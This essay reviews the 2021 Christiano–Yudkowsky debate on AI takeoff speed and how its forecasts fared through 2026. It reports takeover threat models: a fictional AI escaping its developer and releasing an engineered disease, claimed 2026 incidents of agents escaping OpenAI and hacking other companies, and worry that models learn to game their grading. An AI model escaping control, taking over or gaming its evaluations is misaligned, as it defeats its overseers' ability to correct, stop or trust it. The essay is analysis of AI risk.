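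Yudkowsky also expected translation to improve a great deal. He thought GPT-3 must already understand language well enough for the task, but that few people were looking for a way to use this ability and it might go unnoticed for a long time. Christiano expected the improvement to come by the "boring" route, in which a company trained a big language model and adjusted it for translation. That route worked, and general models became good translators with little special adjustment. This slightly favours Christiano, since no outsider with a clever trick overtook the large laboratories.

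Yudkowsky said more than Christiano about companion chatbots. He expected romantic chatbots to earn $1 billion a year before AI had "freedom-of-the-road", and suspected they might already have passed that sum in China. He could imagine that by 2031 a $100 billion companion industry would be causing a growing moral panic. Christiano expected the technology to arrive before social acceptance, so that acceptance would set the pace.

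The panic over companion chatbots came early. In 2025 American regulators questioned several companies about the risks these chatbots pose to children, and Character.AI, one of the best-known services, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Revenue was slower to come, with the analytics firm Appfigures estimating that dedicated companion apps would earn about $120 million worldwide in 2025. That estimate excludes revenue from people who use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for company, and it probably misses much of the Chinese market. Yudkowsky's larger guess still had five years left to come true.

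Driverless taxis were earning more than that by the end of 2025. Waymo, Google's sister company, gave about 14 million rides during the year, which would bring in $280 million at $20 a ride. On these figures, neither industry had reached $1 billion. But Yudkowsky never explained what he meant by freedom of the road, though Christiano had asked whether it meant something more ambitious than taxis and trucks. If it did, the outcome was still undecided.

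Christiano gave a one in three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving cars in 2024. If it didn't, he gave Waymo a 10% chance of having reached about half of the big American cities. That left a 60% chance that neither would happen, and neither did. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a driver ready to take over, and Waymo was selling driverless rides to the general public in only three metropolitan areas. The forecast was sensible, but it can't count against Yudkowsky, who gave no odds.

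### Through the human range

Near the start of the September chat, Christiano pointed out a difference between their views that should show up in almost every field. Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that AI would go quickly from much worse than people to much better, while Christiano expected it to "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". Christiano wasn't sure they could turn this into a bet, and they never did.

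His forecast was most clearly right about driving. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Five years later its cars had fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on the roads they covered, but they still could not handle many roads and kinds of weather that an ordinary driver could. Office work looks similar. At the end of 2026 the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff, years after people had begun using such models at work every day.

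AI improved much faster at mathematics than it had at chess. It took about three years to go from failing many school word problems to winning an Olympiad gold, and little more than another year to prove theorems no person had been able to prove. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from ordinary club level to beating the world champion in 1997. Four years is still much longer than the hours or months in which Yudkowsky thought an AI might go from subhuman to superhuman. Throughout, AI was as good at mathematics as some people and worse than others, and anyone could watch it improve.

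This is the best evidence for Christiano among the forecasts, because it covers many tasks and doesn't depend on one contest or one company's shares. It would be stronger evidence if Yudkowsky had committed to the opposite prediction. When Christiano raised the point in the chat, Yudkowsky replied that his more confident claims were about what happens after AI "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere". He had also allowed that AI might take a couple of years to pass through the human range. Four years in that range at mathematics is a little longer than he described, but he could still expect the AI that ends the world to pass through it within hours.

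## What each side conceded, reframed or later changed

Christiano and Yudkowsky both conceded something in 2021, though less than some of their remarks suggest. Sometimes one of them admitted that he had been wrong, or that events could prove him wrong. At other times he restated his old claim in new terms, which can be mistaken for a concession. Evidence of any real change of mind has to come from their later statements, made when both were warning the public about AI more than arguing with each other.

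### Christiano's odds and conditions

Scott Alexander thought of Christiano as the leading gradualist until they talked. He then wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Christiano's gradualism was only "a relative position", since Christiano put the chance of fast takeoff at about one in three. Christiano used nearly the same figure, 30%, when he set out the Olympiad bet in February 2022.

A fast takeoff would count against Christiano less than "Takeoff speeds" might suggest, because he gave it about a one-in-three chance. If an opponent gave it a 95% chance, a fast takeoff would favour the opponent by a factor of about 2.9 (0.95/0.33), while a slow one would favour Christiano by a factor of about 13 (0.67/0.05). Yudkowsky gave no figure, but he called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, so he had more to lose if he was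 wrong.

In the chat, Christiano admitted that a hard takeoff was very likely if people held AI back from AI research and then relented, and that a Dyson sphere by 2025 would prove him wrong. With those exceptions, his forecast applies only to a world in which people use AI as it improves and superintelligence is still many years away.

Christiano said his main update was that Yudkowsky expected a sudden end but no sudden profits. This changed his understanding of Yudkowsky's view but not his own forecast.

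Christiano also partly conceded a point about how he had argued. In the comments under his published transcript with Yudkowsky, he wrote that he felt he held "the epistemic high ground", because he would bet on anything and Yudkowsky would not. But he also doubted that betting was a good use of their time, and said that if they were going to drop the subject, it had been particularly bad of him to claim the high ground.

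### What Yudkowsky admitted

Yudkowsky partly accepted Christiano's criticism that he would have predicted 2015 to 2020 badly. He said those years had come out "to a much more Eliezerish side than Eliezer" on a spectrum from Hanson's position to his own, and that this "sure is a case of me being wrong". Elsewhere, he saw the same trend as a hint that general intelligence might need fewer parts than he had supposed.

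Yudkowsky's admission of error is unusual because it makes him look more right than before. It also depends on comparing his views with Hanson's. Hanson had expected AI to stay specialised, and GPT-3 was evidence against that. Christiano had no such expectation, so evidence against Hanson's view isn't necessarily evidence against his.

Yudkowsky partly conceded when Christiano complained about being grouped with the people Hanson had convinced. He replied that Christiano belonged to "a distinct and more clueful class" than the early effective altruists who went along with Hanson.

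Yudkowsky's other concessions were about what his view allows, including 10% world growth from AI, early universality, and a path to AGI that already attracts heavy investment. He found it easiest to imagine AGI further along such a path, and a bit harder to imagine it right in the middle of the investment rush.

These admissions do little to weaken his argument, because he expected the same ending in every case. They do somewhat weaken his credibility as a forecaster, because a theory that allows for both a boom and stagnation gains little support when either one happens.

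Yudkowsky made one small concession about the evidence. On 19 October 2021, in the discussion he and Christiano later published, he posted a graph that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he posted something he thought favored his own view, and in the argument that followed, Christiano gave the clearest account of the basis for his.

### The assumption Christiano could not do without

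The new example was EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Its median score was 2.8 times the previous best for that amount of play. Yudkowsky wrote that, if true, this looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". His reasons were that EfficientZero was the kind of AI he considered closest to AGI, and that DeepMind had worked hard on an earlier version.

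He and Rohin Shah agreed that the ratio of scores was a poor measure, and that a better one was how much more practice the older program would need to catch up. Gwern guessed that it would need about four times as much. Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher, but he guessed that the field had also improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so another fourfold gain was not extraordinary. Few people had been trying to make programs learn Atari games that quickly, and DeepMind's program had not held the record.

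Yudkowsky asked whether this was an excuse. Christiano answered that he had never claimed jumps don't happen, only that they are unusual in crowded fields, and that valuable problems attract crowds. If DeepMind had put serious effort into the same task and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress, and its success would have been evidence against his view.

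Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view needed the research that leads to world-shaking AI to be in the mainstream rather than in some odd corner. Christiano said something like that was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He said a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view, and more so if the application were bigger or the field less crowded.

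This improves on "Takeoff speeds", where it is hard to tell which surprises would count against Christiano. The assumption still held in December 2026, when the most capable systems were language models and no other line of AI research had attracted as much money. Yudkowsky could say that he had allowed for this too, but a different outcome would have counted against Christiano's view.

Yudkowsky argued that if EfficientZero shouldn't change anyone's views much, then by the same standard neither should most of the graph he had posted as evidence for Christiano. He also refused to take all the blame for misreading Christiano. He complained that Christiano spent too little time pointing to specific real events and explaining how they did or didn't fit his view.

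### From output to abilities

The largest change in how Christiano put his case came late in the chat, when he moved from doublings of world output to the claim that earlier systems "could do practically the same thing" as the one that ends the world.

The claim about earlier systems can be true even if the four-year doubling never happens. For example, an AI might start improving itself without help and reach superintelligence in seventeen months, when systems built a year earlier could have done the same in about three years. Meanwhile, most companies might still be working out how to use the previous generation, and the world economy might grow by 4%.

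Christiano still stood by the economic forecast when he said this, since a few minutes later he offered to bet on 10% growth. But he could pass the test set by the later version even after failing the one in the essay.

### "Everyone still dies"

Yudkowsky went further and shifted the question from economic growth to whether people survive. He extended his story about using a language model on Twitter to win support for housing, so that the campaign also led to open borders and doubled world output in four years. In the story, real AGI takes those full four years to arrive and then ends the world. He concluded, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES."

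That story meets Christiano's criterion for slow takeoff. Yudkowsky repeated the line about the company selling a superhuman translator. The next day he considered a world of many small, well-funded improvements and wrote that he thought everybody would still die in it.

One commenter objected that the essay is about how fast AI progresses, and that human extinction is a different question. The commenter called Yudkowsky's line a "bucket error", meaning that it treats two separate questions as one.

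| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | Warnings come early and people use them | Yudkowsky's Twitter story |
| Sudden takeoff | The first developer has already solved alignment | The ending Yudkowsky thought most likely |

"Everyone still dies" is not a rebuttal to the forecast about output, because someone could accept it in full and still expect a four-year doubling first. It is a better reply to the hope, often held alongside the forecast, that a gradual takeoff gives people time to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky thought they would waste the time. If an early AI avoided doing things its operators disliked, he expected them to cheer at how good it was, when it had only begun to learn what they would punish. Even if they got scared and stopped, he thought they would fail to align it and somebody else would carry on. This claim about alignment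 and human folly needs its own defence, which the commentary mostly leaves out.

Raemon, who had complained about the word "slow", also doubted that the smooth takeoff Christiano expected would be safer than a sudden one. Raemon argued that the world would keep changing during a smooth takeoff, so a plan to use the first powerful AI to stop everyone else from building another may be out of date before anyone can carry it out. Raemon added that unintelligent systems running out of control could kill everyone before any superintelligence existed.

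### What readers made of it

Rafael Harth, a LessWrong user, asked readers of the transcript whom they agreed with before and after reading it, on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). Thirty-five people answered, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the median moved from 5 to 7, towards Yudkowsky.

The survey is weak evidence even about readers of LessWrong. As another user pointed out, the people who answered had chosen to finish a very long transcript and then read the comments. They gave their "before" rating only after reading several hours of Yudkowsky's criticism, set against short extracts from an essay whose author did not appear until the last part. One respondent found the post too confusing to change any opinion. Another agreed with Yudkowsky more about the need to act than about the probabilities, and a single scale can't separate the two.

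Forecasters on Metaculus moved in the same direction but much less. Their estimate of the probability that a four-year doubling would come first fell by about four points, to 69%, which was almost exactly Christiano's own estimate. Alexander summed up the result as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally".

### Christiano from 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano agreed that most people badly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. He expected this to take years rather than decades, with a real chance of months. But he repeated his claim about earlier systems, arguing that before any AI could overpower everyone with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have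 killed people in more boring ways or have advanced research enormously.

His dates then moved a long way.

| When | How soon | How sudden or dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 | 30% chance of a hard takeoff |
| April 2023 | – | 22% chance that AI eventually takes over |
| October 2023 | 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere | – |
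| November 2026 | One chance in three of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | About 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year |

The rows measure different things, but no choice of definitions could explain a change of that size.

He gave the November figures in an interview with Patel, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's board. He said the risk had gone from hypothetical to severe within six to twelve months. He gave his three-year warning in the first of three lectures in Toronto that month. Wells records that he used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the American military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models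 are learning to game the grading.

The one-year and three-year warnings are consistent, since a 10% risk each year would compound to 27% over three years. Christiano expected a much higher risk if developers continued without precautions that slowed them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, puts the chance of disaster in that case at 50%. Christiano was one of many people revising their dates that month. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz treats Christiano's forecast as a response to a new METR report about the pace of AI research.

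Christiano has clearly changed his mind about dates and near-term risk. It is harder to tell whether he has changed his mind about takeoff, but his new numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2018 forecast. If superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and output begins its first one-year doubling at once, the slow-takeoff claim holds only if output has doubled since November 2023. Output grew by only about 10% in the first three years of that period, so it would have to grow by about 80% in the last. If the one-year doubling begins in November 2029 instead, growth must average about 25% a year from late 2026, and the OECD expects 3.3%. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year therefore implies close to the same chance that the essay's main prediction fails within a year, unless the need to build factories and get permits slows growth for long enough afterwards.

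The 2025 Olympiad gold also points towards a hard takeoff, since Christiano had said that such a result might raise his probability of one to 50%. The intelligence explosion he described to Patel points the same way, because it looks much like the software-only takeoff he had thought unlikely in 2021. He argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it. Patel also asked him why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that AI progress had doubled. One would expect such a gap before a takeoff that has little visible effect on the economy.

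None of this means that Christiano now accepts Yudkowsky's account of how AI improves. His claim about earlier systems could still be true if takeoff happens in 2027, since a long line of weaker models has been speeding up programming and research for years. The economy may not have had time to respond.

Christiano's advice in 2026 is in tension with an admission he made in 2021. He wanted the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms for security reasons. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If China stole a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, the American laboratories would no longer be able to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Yet in 2021 his own example of how a hard takeoff could happen was people holding back from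 using AI and then relenting. The cases differ because the models keep improving in the 2021 example, while a halt to work on algorithms would stop them from getting better. But companies would keep building data centres during a halt, so whoever resumed the research would have more computing power. Christiano seems to prefer a later and perhaps faster takeoff in secure laboratories to an earlier one in laboratories whose models can be stolen.

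### Who expects a slow takeoff now

By 2026 the people who expected a slow takeoff were no longer mainly Christiano's allies. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversations, describes the change in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). Ten years ago, she writes, people argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even those who worry little about extinction often expect AGI within five or ten years. She suspects that many of them stay calm because they think AGI will take a very long time to change the physical world.

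Cotra finds the usual definition of takeoff, the time from AGI to superintelligence, too vague to be very useful. She suggests measuring progress in physical technology instead. Supposing AI could do all the intellectual work of the world's engineers in 2028, she asks how many years of progress at the old human pace batteries, robots and spacecraft would make in each calendar year. Someone who answers "one or two" expects a far slower takeoff than Christiano ever did. Christiano and Yudkowsky would both give a much larger number, so their disagreement looks small next to the gap between them and these newer sceptics.

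### Yudkowsky from 2022 to 2026

Yudkowsky's position changed less in his later statements. In *AGI Ruin* he still thought that fast gains in ability were likely and could break many safety measures at once, and he again cited the case of humans. In March 2023 he argued in *Time* magazine that a six-month pause would not be enough and that governments should shut down the training of the largest models everywhere.

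*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, takes its title from the angriest line of the commentary. Yudkowsky and Soares count the date of superintelligence and the path to it as hard to predict and decline to guess either, but they consider the outcome easy to predict. Their main claim no longer needs a fast takeoff, and their illustrative story is fairly slow by Yudkowsky's earlier standards, far from the three seconds of the commentary. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, spends a long time gathering money, computers and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease, all before it becomes superintelligent.

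The book changes the emphasis of Yudkowsky's argument. He had said in 2021 that his view didn't depend on any particular scenario, and the book's website still uses the nuclear chain reaction to explain why AI might cross a threshold and take off. But someone who had read only the book would take from it a claim about who survives, and could agree with that claim while accepting everything Christiano wrote about speed.

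In a September 2026 look back at the book's first year, Yudkowsky and colleagues write that ordinary programmers began "feeling the AI" once agents could finish software tasks that take hours, and that Anthropic found its Mythos model could hack at the level of a national government. By their account, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, escaped onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI more or less admitted this at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the situation had been much worse than the company's first announcements implied.

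This is much closer to the "crazy stuff" that Christiano expected before the most powerful AI than to business as usual. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who had said that a smaller disaster before the final one wouldn't surprise him. He doubted that people would respond in proportion, and the laboratories went on releasing stronger models through the autumn.

Yudkowsky has not had to revise his dates, because he rarely gave any, and he was already close to certain of the danger in 2021. Christiano has moved towards him on urgency, and both now want the leading laboratories to stop some of what they are doing. Christiano wants work on algorithms to wait until the laboratories can protect their models and secrets. He thinks no single method available today has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will find a better one during the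 intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky wants an international ban, and he doesn't think anyone should start the explosion counting on finding a method of control while it is under way.
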